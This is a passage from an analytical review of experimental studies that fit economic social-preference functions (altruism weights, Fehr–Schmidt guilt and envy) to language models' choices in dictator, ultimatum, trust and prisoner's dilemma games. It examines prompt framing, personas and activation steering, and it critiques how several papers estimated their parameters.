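They then fitted the constant-elasticity function to the pooled choices. They report a weight on the chooser's own payoff of 0.512 for GPT-3.5 and 0.735 for people, which leaves an altruism weight (a) of 0.488 and 0.265. The exponent r, which is higher when the chooser cares more about the total than about equality, was 0.520 for GPT-3.5 and 0.330 for people. With these values, the function predicts that GPT-3.5 would give £4.75 of £10 in an ordinary dictator game and the average person would give £1.79. If the experimenter triples the dictator's gift, the predictions rise to £7.48 and £2.73.

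Setting the temperature to 0.5 or 1 left the CCEI about the same and did not significantly change the average parameters, though the estimates of r became more scattered. GPT-3.5 failed to give a valid answer 4.7 and 9.8 per cent of the time at these settings, respectively, and Chen and colleagues excluded those cases. Describing the decision maker in the prompt as young or elderly, female or male, more or less educated, or Asian or African American did not matter either. Other roles may matter more, as Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving language models expert personas, such as "economist", substantially reduced their compliance with GARP.

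GPT-3.5's choices became much less consistent when Chen and colleagues changed how the prompt presented them. The original prompt stated prices in the form "1 point = X units". When they reversed this to "Y points = 1 unit" and left the budgets unchanged, the mean CCEI in the social domain fell from 0.997 to 0.698, and 88 per cent of the sets scored below 0.9. When they instead replaced the free choice with 11 ready-made divisions of each budget, the mean fell to 0.871. Both changes also made people less consistent, but by a smaller amount. Chen and colleagues declined to estimate preferences from either version because they could not be confident that the choices reflected any utility function. The altruism weight of 0.488 therefore describes GPT-3.5 only when prices are stated in the original form.

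### One weight for several games

Budget choices are all elicitation tasks, in which nobody responds to the model's choice. Mei, Xie and colleagues looked for a common preference across different kinds of games in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). They had versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about risk, with 30 separate sessions for each role. They compared the results with records of 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the same games on a teaching platform.

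Their utility function is a weighted average of the two payoffs,

U = b · own + (1 − b) · other,

so the altruism weight is 1 − b. For each value of b, they worked out the best expected score a player could reach against a partner drawn from the human data. They then measured by what proportion the chatbot's actual choices fell short of it, squared the shortfalls and averaged them. The best b is the one with the smallest average error. Over all the games this was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. Mei and colleagues conclude that the chatbots act as if they were maximising an average of their own and their partner's payoff.

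When b was estimated separately for each game, it was near 0.5 in every game except the ultimatum game, where it was 1, the value for pure selfishness. This isn't a serious contradiction for a proposer, because offering half is also close to the most profitable choice when people reject low offers.

A bigger problem is that a weight of 0.5 fits almost any choice in some of these games. In the dictator game, every division of the $100 has the same total, so a player who weights both payoffs equally is indifferent between them, and no choice falls short of the best one. The same is true of the receiver in the trust game, who divides a fixed sum, and of the public goods game, where contributing a dollar costs the contributor 50 cents and gives each other player 50 cents. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same team, plots the errors game by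 game. In these three games, the error at b = 0.5 rounds to zero for people and for all five chatbots tested, although the people and the chatbots played quite differently.

The linear formula ignores how the total is divided, so Mei and colleagues refitted the data with the constant-elasticity function at r = 1/2, which favours equal payoffs when the weights are equal. People looked more selfish under this function. Xie and colleagues fitted the same function to the flagship chatbots of mid-2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2), and the best-fitting weight stayed at or near 0.5. The chatbots' equal weighting therefore holds in this fairer test, largely because they kept dividing money equally.

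Xie and colleagues also estimated b from choice probabilities, using a formula with the choice noise fixed at 1. In the dictator game, the linear version gave values between 0.498 and 0.501 for all five chatbots, with small standard errors. But the fitted function poorly describes the chatbots' choices, which were nearly always $50. At b = 0.5, which represents equal concern for both players, every division scores the same, so the function assigns the same probability to $0, $50 and $100.

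Xie and colleagues also found a counterexample in Gemini 1.5 Pro, which usually split the money equally as a dictator but often offered between $90 and $99 of $100 as a proposer. The risk of rejection gives a proposer a reason to offer more than a dictator would give, but not that much more, since most people accept half. The paper also scored each player's inconsistency by comparing its error curves across games. With the linear formula, the scores were 0.108 for Mistral Large 2, 0.114 for people and 0.143 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human score pools many individuals with different preferences, so a language model with one preference should score much lower.

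### Motives and the other player's conduct

A single weight on the other player's payoff leaves out dislike of unequal payoffs and responses to how the other player has behaved. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, tested for both in eight language models: two from the GPT family, four from Meta's LLaMA family and two from Mistral. In each dictator game, the language model chose between two options, each of which gave each player 0, 200, 400 or 600 points. There are 240 possible choices, excluding pairs of identical options.

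For every choice, the researchers recorded which option each of four motives would favour. Suppose one option gives both players 400 points and the other gives the chooser 600 and the partner 200. Self-interest and competitiveness (the wish to be further ahead of the partner) both favour the second option. Dislike of inequality favours the first. Concern for the combined payoff favours neither, since both options add up to 800. A regression over many such choices shows which motives predict which option is chosen.

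Most of the eight models did not choose purely from self-interest, and their choices often reflected concern for the total payoff. Larger GPT and Mistral models were less self-interested than smaller ones, but larger LLaMA models were more so. So if language models have social preferences, they don't all develop the same one as their size increases. The regression also uses only which option each motive favors, not how strongly, so giving up 200 of 600 points counts the same whether it raises the partner's payoff from nothing to 400 or from nothing to 600. Its coefficients can therefore rank the motives but not estimate α, β or the altruism weight.

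To measure reciprocity, Leng and Yuan added an earlier round in which the other player helped or harmed either the language model itself or someone else while the model watched. They then calculated how often the model picked the kinder option after help, minus how often it did so after harm. Most models showed reciprocity in both versions. This is compatible with a single preference, but the utility function then needs a parameter for the other player's conduct, like Charness and Rabin's θ. It may also need one for the other player's identity, because the more capable models more often treated partners differently depending on whether they shared a group with the model, such as a home town.

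The language models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Mentions of altruism, fairness and cooperation made a generous choice more likely, and mentions of self-interest and competition made one less likely. A supporter of the coherent-preference view can cite this agreement between reasons and choices, but because the choice depends on the reasoning, the two would tend to agree even if the model raised different considerations next time.

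### Cooperating with a defector

An equal split in the dictator game could reflect either a dislike of inequality or concern for the other player's payoff. The sequential prisoner's dilemma that Bauer and colleagues used can separate the two. Each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 5.

Consider the second mover under Charness and Rabin's function, with weight ρ on the other player's payoff when ahead and σ when behind. After cooperation, cooperating scores 30, because the payoffs are equal. Defecting scores

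(1 − ρ) · 50 + ρ · 5 = 50 − 45ρ,

so the second mover cooperates if ρ is at least 4/9, or about 0.44. After defection, defecting scores 10 and cooperating scores

(1 − σ) · 5 + σ · 50 = 5 + 45σ,

so the second mover cooperates if σ is at least 1/9, or about 0.11. In Fehr and Schmidt's function σ equals −α, and cooperating with a defector scores 5 − 45α. That is below 10 for every α of zero or more. An envious player will not pay 5 points to end up 45 behind, and a player with no envy at all will not pay them either.

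Bauer and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 200 times each at the default temperature of 1. Each prompt asked for five things: a first move, a reply to defection, a reply to cooperation, and two forecasts of how often a human second mover would cooperate, one for each possible first move. The human figures come from 96 people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. The two replies sort every run into one of four patterns, shown here as percentages:

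| Replies as second mover | Weights required | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | ρ ≥ 4/9, σ ≥ 1/9 | 35.5 | 64 | 9 |
| Copies the first mover | ρ ≥ 4/9, σ < 1/9 | 29.5 | 29 | 38 |
| Does the opposite | ρ < 4/9, σ ≥ 1/9 | 34 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Always defects | ρ < 4/9, σ < 1/9 | 1 | 2.5 | 47 |

A Fehr–Schmidt player can only copy the first mover or always defect. GPT-4 cooperated unconditionally in 64 per cent of runs and did the opposite of the first mover in some others, so it cooperated with a defector 68.5 per cent of the time. Choice noise can't explain this rate under the envy formula, because noise pulls the probability of the worse option up towards one half but never past it, and with 200 runs the observed rate is more than five standard errors above one half. GPT-4's choices in this game therefore require a positive weight on the payoff of someone who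 is doing better, even after that person has defected.

GPT-4's first moves also support this view. On average, it forecast that a human would cooperate 65.3 per cent of the time after cooperation and 58.8 per cent after defection. Given those forecasts, a selfish player would defect, expecting 33.5 points from defecting and 21.3 from cooperating, but GPT-4 cooperated in 88 per cent of runs. This fits the welfare function with ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1/9, under which cooperating scores 23.1 and defecting 20.3. The forecasts were far too optimistic, since only 16 per cent of people cooperated after a defection.

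GPT-3.5's choices allow a rough check of one study against another. Chen and colleagues fitted a function to its budget choices. When the other player defects, this function scores cooperating (5 points for GPT-3.5 and 50 for the other player) at 21.4 and defecting at 10. When the other player cooperates, it scores cooperating at 30 and defecting at 22.4. The function therefore predicts cooperation in both cases, and GPT-3.5 cooperated 69.5 per cent of the time after defection and 65 per cent after cooperation. But in a third of runs it defected against a cooperator and cooperated with a defector, a pattern that is hard to explain by any familiar social preference.

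Bauer and colleagues base their main conclusion on a broader calculation of the share of runs in which all the choices and forecasts could come from somebody maximising Charness and Rabin's function without θ. This share was 84.5 per cent for GPT-3.5, 97 per cent for GPT-4 and 79.2 per cent for people. Pure self-interest could explain only 0.5, 2.5 and 26 per cent of runs, respectively. They describe GPT's cooperation as more rational, in this sense, than the human subjects'.

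Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the test is easy to pass. Bauer and colleagues let the weights differ between the eight possible combinations of first move and replies. Every pattern of replies fits some pair of weights, so a run can fail only if its first move doesn't suit its forecasts. When they generated 200 sets of choices and forecasts at random, 72.5 per cent passed. GPT-3.5's pass rate was 12 percentage points higher than that, and GPT-4's was almost 25 points higher. More importantly, the test checks each run separately, so although most runs were individually coherent, they may not have shared the same weights, as a single preference would require. No single pair of weights can match the replies in more than 64 per cent of GPT-4's runs unless the function also allows for noise.

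GPT-4's varied replies could come from a single preference combined with random noise. Suppose it had the same preference in every run and cooperated with a probability of 93 per cent after cooperation and 68.5 per cent after defection, with each reply drawn independently. It would then cooperate in both cases in 63.7 per cent of runs, only after cooperation in 29.3 per cent, only after defection in 4.8 per cent, and in neither case in 2.2 per cent. These shares almost exactly match the observed ones. GPT-3.5's replies do not fit this pattern, because independent draws would produce about 21 runs that always defect, and there were only two. A good fit is weak evidence of a single preference, however, because the human replies also come close to fitting, and people's social preferences are known to differ widely.

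*Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* (Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld, 2025) later reported the same broad pattern for GPT-4 Turbo. The model cooperated more than people did and overestimated how much they would cooperate, but its decisions still matched a formal account of preferences for fairness and efficiency.

### Can one pair of weights describe GPT-4?

The studies by Mei and by Bauer both used GPT-4 in 2023, so their results can be combined. Weights of ρ = 0.7 and σ = 0.2, with choice noise of 5 points, predict that GPT-4 in Bauer's game will cooperate 91 per cent of the time after cooperation and 69 per cent after defection. The observed rates were 93 and 68.5 per cent. Other values also fit, because two cooperation rates are not enough to determine both weights and the noise. But if ρ is at most 1, σ must lie between 0.11 and 0.28.

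The same weights predict GPT-4's behaviour as a dictator. While it has more than the recipient, giving another dollar changes its utility by 2ρ − 1, a gain of 0.4. Beyond the equal split, the change is 2σ − 1, a loss of 0.6, so it should give exactly half. It always did in the sessions that Mei and colleagues ran. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it should accept any offer, since both payoffs count positively and rejection destroys both. The lowest offer GPT-4 would accept was most often $1. The best evidence for the coherent view is that two weights account for equal splits, acceptance of very low offers and cooperation with a defector, which might otherwise seem unrelated.

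Two observations don't fit this view. First, GPT-4's minimum acceptable offers had a second peak at $50, although no player with a positive σ would turn down $49. Second, its answers changed with the role it was given. It mostly accepted $1 when told to play as a mathematician and mostly demanded $50 when told to play as a legislator. Noise around a single preference would not produce two separate peaks, or move the answers from one to the other when only the role changes.

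The other misfit comes from the trust game. Suppose the sender transfers $50 of $100, leaving the sender with $50 and the receiver with $150. With σ = 0.2, the receiver should return $50, so that each player has $100. But when the investment was smaller, GPT-4 tended to return the investment plus half the profit, which is double the amount sent. Xie and colleagues found the same habit in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tended to return $100 of the $150, leaving the sender with $150 and the receiver with $50. For this to be the best choice, the receiver would have to value the sender's dollar more than its own even while behind. Gratitude might make it do so, but a simpler explanation is that the models follow a rule about repaying loans and sharing profits, regardless of what each player ends up with.

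### What a high score leaves open

The main objection to the coherent-preference view is that rigid rules pass the consistency tests perfectly. On the two budgets described above, a dictator who always equalises payoffs takes £6.67 and leaves £6.67 both times. One who keeps everything takes £10 and then £20. One who spends half the points on each person takes £5 and leaves £10, then takes £10 and leaves £5. None of them contradicts an earlier choice, so all three have a CCEI of 1. Andrews stresses that many utility functions can fit the same choices, and that a language model may be perfectly coherent while pursuing a terrible objective. A score of 0.997 therefore rules out muddled choices, but the model may still be following a simple rule for dividing the money.

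Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this by checking whether GPT-3.5 bought less of whatever became more expensive. They used a correlation that is −1 for a perfectly regular response to prices and zero for no response. In the social domain it averaged −0.951 for GPT-3.5 and −0.681 for people. A dictator who always equalises payoffs or keeps everything would show no such response. One who spends half the budget on each person would score −1, so this check alone can't exclude that rule, but the fitted exponent r can, because r would be 0 under that rule and GPT-3.5's estimate was 0.520.

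A fourth rule fits much better. The chooser divides the points in proportion to what a point is worth to each person, so if a point is worth three times as much to the stranger as to the chooser, the stranger gets three quarters of the points. With £10 to divide and a tripled gift, the chooser passes on £7.50, almost the same as the £7.48 predicted from GPT-3.5's choices. The constant-elasticity function gives exactly this rule when a = 0.5 and r = 0.5, and GPT-3.5's estimates were a = 0.488 and r = 0.520.

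The estimates from the other domains make the suspicion stronger. In all four, the function contains a weight on one of the two goods and an exponent that governs how readily the chooser substitutes one for the other:

| What the points bought | GPT-3.5: weight, exponent | People: weight, exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Own payment or a stranger's | 0.512, 0.520 | 0.735, 0.330 |
| Payment today or in a month | 0.504, 0.466 | 0.513, 0.981 |
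| Two risky assets | 0.508, 0.488 | 0.618, 0.335 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.501, 0.491 | 0.583, 0.386 |

People valued their own money over a stranger's much more strongly than they valued meat over tomatoes, but GPT-3.5 treated the two choices almost identically. Its altruism weight may therefore reflect only a way of dividing points between any two things according to the exchange rates in the prompt, rather than concern for the stranger. This would also help explain why its consistency collapsed when the exchange rates were written the other way round. A larger number means a cheaper item under "1 point = X units" but a more expensive one under "Y points = 1 unit", so a model that kept responding to the printed numbers in the same way would no longer follow the actual prices.

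A defender can reply that economists define a preference by the choices, whatever produces them. By that definition, even a mechanical rule is a coherent preference if the model follows it under every description of the same budgets. That is correct, but GPT-3.5 did not follow the proportional rule that consistently.

GPT-4's cooperation with defectors is harder to explain away, because Bauer's prompt contains no exchange rates to copy, and a rule of equalising payoffs would have led it to defect. Some of the cooperation could still come from a habit of answering "B", which would look like unconditional cooperation because all 200 runs used the same text, in which cooperating is always "action B".

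## The view that preferences are regular only within a given context

On the second view, a fitted coefficient describes a language model and its prompt together. GPT-4 mostly accepted $1 when told to play as a mathematician and mostly demanded $50 as a legislator, which is hard to explain if it has one preference. Someone who holds the second view would fit separate parameters to each role. Language model m has parameters θ(m) on the first view and θ(m, c) on the second, where c is the context.

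If preferences are regular only within a given context, choices under one wording should stay orderly when the payoffs change, and a given change of wording should have a repeatable effect. Without these predictions the view can't be tested, because a researcher who may choose new parameters for every prompt can fit any result. Most of the evidence comes from Cook and colleagues, who fitted Fehr and Schmidt's function to a set of language models and then tried to change the result by rewording the game, assigning characters and altering the models' internal activity.

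### One game in three wordings

The study covered ten open-weight language models: Google's Gemma 3; Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick; Mistral v0.3, Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2; AllenAI's OLMo 2; and Microsoft's Phi 4, Phi 4 Reasoning and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. All ten were public by the end of 2025, and most are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so they are well behind the strongest current systems.

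Each language model gave 120 answers in a dictator game. The dictator names a proportion p of the pot to offer, and keeps the whole pot if the recipient refuses. The size of the pot varied, and some prompts asked for a written rationale as well as a number. In one wording the language model divides the pot with the user. In another it reads about a game between Player A and Player B and learns that it is Player A. In the third it only helps Player A decide. The regressions in the paper imply these average offers, as percentages of the pot, when the prompt asks for no rationale:

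| Language model | Advises Player A | Plays as Player A | Divides with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5 | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8 | 43.7 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 50.9 |
| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 44.3 | 36.1 |
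| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 46.6 | 34.2 |

Scout and the two versions of Mistral Small offer about half as Player A and almost nothing as Player A's adviser. For these three models, the features of the prompt explain 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in offers. Their answers look erratic when pooled but are quite predictable from the wording, as the second view requires.

However, the drop from playing to advising may occur simply because Scout and Mistral Small are following instructions. The advice prompt includes a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible, which is absent from the other two prompts. The two playing prompts make a better comparison because they differ only in who is speaking and who receives the money. Mistral Small 3.1 gives 44 per cent to Player B and 16 per cent to the user, while Maverick gives 1.5 per cent to Player B and 20 per cent to the user.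 So the wording matters even when the goal stays the same, but its effect is in opposite directions for different language models, and a researcher would have to learn it separately for each one.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) also found that the role matters. It used a psychological test that measures concern for others, in which each item offers nine ways to divide money. The scores depended on whether the prompt asked a language model to choose for itself or to predict what others would prefer.

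The evidence for stability within a wording is that offers hardly changed with the size of the pot. Cook and colleagues regard this as a sign of consistent preferences. It is a weak test because the prompt asks for a proportion between 0 and 1, so a language model can answer 0.5 without using the pot size at all. A better test would vary the price of giving, which none of the three prompts does.

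### The fitted coefficients

To estimate preferences, Cook and colleagues treat the pot as 1 and write the value of an offer as

v(p) = (1 − p) − β · max(1 − 2p, 0) − α · max(2p − 1, 0).

This is Fehr and Schmidt's function, with β for guilt and α for envy (the paper swaps the two letters). The researchers allowed offers in steps of a tenth of the pot, turned the values into probabilities with choice noise λ, and searched for the three parameters that made the observed offers most likely. They published the results as logarithms, which are converted back in the table below. The last column is calculated from the other three, as explained below.

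| Language model | Guilt (β) | Envy (α) | Noise (λ) | Guilt that fits equally well if envy is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
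| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.49 |

Gemma 3 is missing because it offered zero every time, and constant answers have no best-fitting parameters. Cook and colleagues infer that its aversion to inequality is very low, but the zeros alone don't show that, because a dictator with a guilt coefficient of 0.45 would also keep everything. Gemma 3 does seem to be responding to the payoffs rather than answering zero out of habit. In a second game, the recipient chooses which of the two shares to take, so a selfish player should split the pot equally. Gemma 3 offered about 49 per cent in that game.

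The paper concludes that every fitted language model except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people are. It compares the models with human values of −0.86 and −0.71 in logarithms, or 0.42 and 0.49, which it credits to a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. It compares the models' guilt coefficients with the 0.42, but that is almost exactly the human average for envy, 0.426. The average for guilt is 0.290 in the version of the meta-analysis that the paper cites. The 0.49 matches neither average.

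Correcting the comparison widens the gap in guilt. Apart from Maverick's, the fitted guilt coefficients are between 3.5 and 8.7 times the value the paper used, and between 5 and 13 times the correct value. The fitted envy coefficients are between 2.6 and 7.7 times the human average. Using the human averages from dictator games alone would not reverse either result, so the mix-up does not weaken the paper's conclusion.

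A more serious problem is that choices at a single price of giving determine only the two ratios (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ, not all three parameters. The last column of the table sets envy to zero, divides the noise by 1 + 2α, and finds the guilt coefficient that leaves every probability unchanged:

β₀ = 1/2 + (2β − 1) / (2 + 4α).

For Phi 4, the published estimates predict that 42 per cent of offers will be exactly half and 22 per cent will be two fifths. A guilt coefficient of 0.71, with no envy and a noise parameter of 0.07, predicts the same percentages. But only the published guilt coefficient, 1.48, implies that someone would destroy some of his own money to reduce his lead.

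The paper reports small standard errors for most of the estimates. The exception is Scout, whose guilt coefficient has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 14. The small errors can't come from the data if a whole range of values fits the data equally well. They more likely reflect where the computer search began. Cook and colleagues also take the low estimates of λ as evidence that the function explains the choices well, but λ can be lowered without improving the fit, as long as the other two parameters change with it.

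Part of the comparison with people still holds. For the eight language models other than Maverick, the first ratio is positive, so the guilt coefficient is above 1/2 whatever the noise. This is higher than the averages in both versions of the human meta-analysis, although Nunnari and Pozzi mention single studies with averages as high as 0.80. A coefficient above 1/2 also only places these language models among the many people who split the money equally. The claim about envy is no longer supported, because an envy coefficient of zero fits just as well as the published ones. The estimates also don't show that Maverick is less averse to being ahead than people are, because its guilt coefficient could be 0.17 or 0.46, and the averages in the meta-analysis lie between those values.

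OLMo 2 is unusual in offering slightly more than half on average. The function can produce such an average only if β is greater than 1 + α. With any envy at all, these parameters would describe a player who willingly destroys money to lose a lead. It seems more sensible to describe OLMo 2's offers as scattered around one half, a little more widely on the high side, than to explain them by guilt and envy.

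Finally, one set of coefficients can't describe a model's behaviour under all three wordings. The estimates for Mistral Small 3.1 predict an average offer of 43 per cent, which matches what it gives as Player A. But it gives 16 per cent when it divides the pot with the user, and recommends about 1 per cent when it advises. A defender of this view would expect the difference and ask for separate estimates for each wording. The paper's regressions show that these estimates would differ, at least in that the guilt coefficient would be above 1/2 in one context and below it in another.

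### Playing the wrong game

The estimates also assume that the language models understood the rules. The option to refuse makes the prompt look like an ultimatum game, but here a refusal gives the dictator the whole pot. A recipient who cares about money, or who dislikes having less than the dictator, should therefore accept any positive offer, and the dictator loses no money if the recipient refuses.

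Some of the written rationales show the opposite belief. Phi 4 justified offering 40 per cent by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted" and that its offer would maximise its own share. Gemma 3, which offered nothing or almost nothing, said it was "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Both are reasons a proposer in an ultimatum game would give. Cook and colleagues report that rationales in the dictator game tended to draw on fairness and on the academic literature about the ultimatum game.

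A selfish player who wrongly fears rejection may offer 40 or 50 per cent, and this will produce a high estimate of guilt. Responses to the advice prompt suggest that the error is common. The prompt states that Player A wants the most points, so the correct advice is to offer nothing, but OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended giving away more than half the pot, and Mistral v0.3 recommended 44 per cent. If a language model gives half away even when told to maximise points, giving half away under another wording does not show that it dislikes inequality. It may have misread the game both times, or have recalled the usual answer to a similar problem.

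A dictator game in which the recipient has no move would fix this problem. Mei and colleagues used one, and GPT-4 still gave half, so misreading can't account for all equal splits. But the coefficients for the ten language models in this study mix at least two things, concern about the other player and a mistaken view of what that player can do.

### Disguises

Cook and colleagues rewrote the game as a series of everyday or commercial problems with the same payoffs, so that language models would not recognise it. In one, a traveller back from Japan can change leftover yen at the full rate or sell it to an acquaintance at a discount of p. In another, a landlord decides how much to cut a tenant's rent. In a third, a currency trader can offer a position to an institutional buyer at a discount, and will get the full market price if the buyer declines. The discount corresponds to the gift in the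 original game, so a selfish seller would set it to zero.

Both versions of Llama 4 gave nothing in the currency-trading disguise or in the yen exchange. The two Phi 4 reasoning variants gave 16 and 13 per cent in the yen exchange, and OLMo 2 gave about 39 per cent, or 17 per cent when it also had to write a rationale. Choices generally shifted towards selfishness, which the researchers connect to social distance, since people are less generous to more distant recipients.

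Their own results count against that explanation. Half the yen prompts described the buyer as the traveller's best friend, but this made no significant difference to any of the five language models for which they report the comparison. The trend also has exceptions. Phi 4 still gave away 53 per cent in the yen exchange, and Gemma 3, which never shared anything in the plain game, granted rent reductions of 12 or 13 per cent.

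The disguised prompts may also need a different baseline, because most of them ask for advice about what somebody else should do, such as "What should the trader choose for p?" Scout and Maverick already recommended giving about 1 per cent when they advised Player A, so the disguise added almost nothing for them. It had a separate effect on OLMo 2, whose advice fell from 53 per cent in the plain game to 39 or 17 per cent in the yen exchange, even though the disguised prompt no longer said that the aim was to get the most points.

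Whether a zero offer to a bank shows a changed preference depends on what the preference is about. A person who shares windfalls equally with a stranger will not normally sell currency below the market price to bring an institution's payoff up to hers. We could say that her guilt coefficient has fallen to zero, or that it applies only to people she is sharing something with. The disguise changes everything except the payoffs, so in Dong and colleagues' terms the behaviour is not portable. But a disguise this heavy changes who the recipient is and what counts as fair, so it is a poor test of whether a language model is sensitive to trivial wording.

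A smaller change, to the wording of a prompt, gives clearer evidence. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) placed a suggested value in the prompts for two social dilemmas. Language models followed the suggestion less when it was worded as a permission and more when it was worded as an instruction, and the wording mattered more than which model was playing. A trivial rephrasing could change the suggestion's influence on the same model from weak to strong. The permission-style wording had the same effect in both games, and this kind of repeatability distinguishes the view that preferences are regular only within a given context from the claim that answers are arbitrary. The paper concludes that nobody can characterise a language model from its behaviour under a single prompt.

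### Personas

Assigning a persona changed the language models' answers much less. Cook and colleagues drew 60 personas from a set of invented biographies that NVIDIA published to mirror the American population, and asked each model to respond as those people would. One persona was a 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm and an occasional competitive streak. Across about 25,000 answers per model, the persona explained 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers and between 1 and 6 per cent for the other six models.

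Gemma 3 gave nothing in the plain game and positive amounts with a persona, though usually less than the other models. Moving the biography between the system prompt and the user's message changed its offers by 18.5 percentage points, compared with at most 3 points for the others. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant, it made the same choice, offering 45 per cent, but gave new reasons for it, citing professional balance and incentives.

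These biographies contain little about how generous a person is, so they don't show that generosity is hard to change by instruction. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* varied a single word in the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. The model gave away 46.4 per cent on average with no persona, 49.1 per cent as a generous decision maker, and 22.1 per cent as a selfish one. This suggests that its behaviour with no persona is already close to its behaviour when told to be generous. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, the word "selfish" would lower the guilt coefficient from above 1/2 to below it for many of the answers.

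### Changing the activations

With open-weight language models, researchers can also intervene after the prompt. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, its activations. A control vector is a direction in that space. To make one, Cook and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that differed by a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference Δ between the two sets of activations. They then added a multiple of it while the language model answered a new prompt:

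new activations = old activations + s · Δ.

Positive values of s pushed offers in the dictator game towards zero, and negative values pushed them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made egalitarian offers when s was extreme. Although all the pairs came from the currency-trading disguise, the vector changed offers considerably in the plain game. This supports the first view, because it suggests that the two wordings draw on something in common. The vector had only a slight effect in the disguise itself, presumably because that wording already pushes offers so strongly towards zero.

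*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, to find the features that differed between the generous and selfish personas. Setting one group of these features to their "selfish" values while keeping the generous prompt cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to an equal number of features chosen at random from the remaining candidates cut it by 0.6 points. A steering vector built from the dictator game also changed choices in other games. As the sender in a trust game, the language model invested 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent when steered towards generosity and 2.8 per cent when steered away from it. Contributions to a public good moved in the same direction. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the vector was not just making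 numbers larger.

The ultimatum game results help to identify what the vector represents. Steering towards generosity raised the proposer's offers, but it also raised the lowest offer the responder would accept. Greater altruism should lower that minimum, because a rejection costs the other player most of the pot. Both changes would fit either a stronger dislike of unequal payoffs, with guilt and envy rising together, or a stronger association with the idea of an equal split, neither of which the altruism weight describes.

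However, stronger steering does not always move behaviour further in the same direction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes an altruism vector that raised average gifts in a dictator game from $15 to $55 out of $100. An average above half requires a guilt coefficient above 1 even if envy is zero, so the strongest steering takes behaviour outside the range that Fehr and Schmidt considered plausible. Mild negative steering made choices slightly more selfish, but stronger negative steering made offers in the dictator and ultimatum games larger again. The paper suggests that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions rather than at opposite ends of one. Strong steering in either direction also produced mismatches between the stated reasoning and the choice, and occasional switches between English and Chinese.

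These experiments show that changing a representation inside a language model can shift several kinds of choice at once. They don't show that the representation has the same value across prompts when nobody intervenes. On the second view, a representation of fairness can be shared across choices, but each prompt sets it to its own level.

### Estimates from the ultimatum game

Two studies estimated guilt and envy from ultimatum games, where a responder can show envy by rejecting a low offer. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, started with nine language models and kept the six that could correctly work out both players' payoffs: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 13B. They sampled each setting 100 times at temperature 1 and reported that the models had higher guilt and lower envy than people. The caption of their main figure gives 56 settings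 for this result, but that is the number in their gambling experiment, and the appendix gives 10 for the ultimatum game.

Within this one context, the better language models made very regular offers. GPT-4 offered 46 per cent on average, and this average varied by about 1 percentage point between pots of different sizes. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 were equally steady, while the averages for Gemini and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied by 6 or 7 points. Because the prompt asked for whole dollars, a model had to adjust its offer to the size of the pot to keep the share constant. The steady shares are therefore better evidence of regular preferences than the unchanging proportions in the dictator game.

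The guilt estimates themselves are unusable. Ross and colleagues calculated

β = 1 − average share offered,

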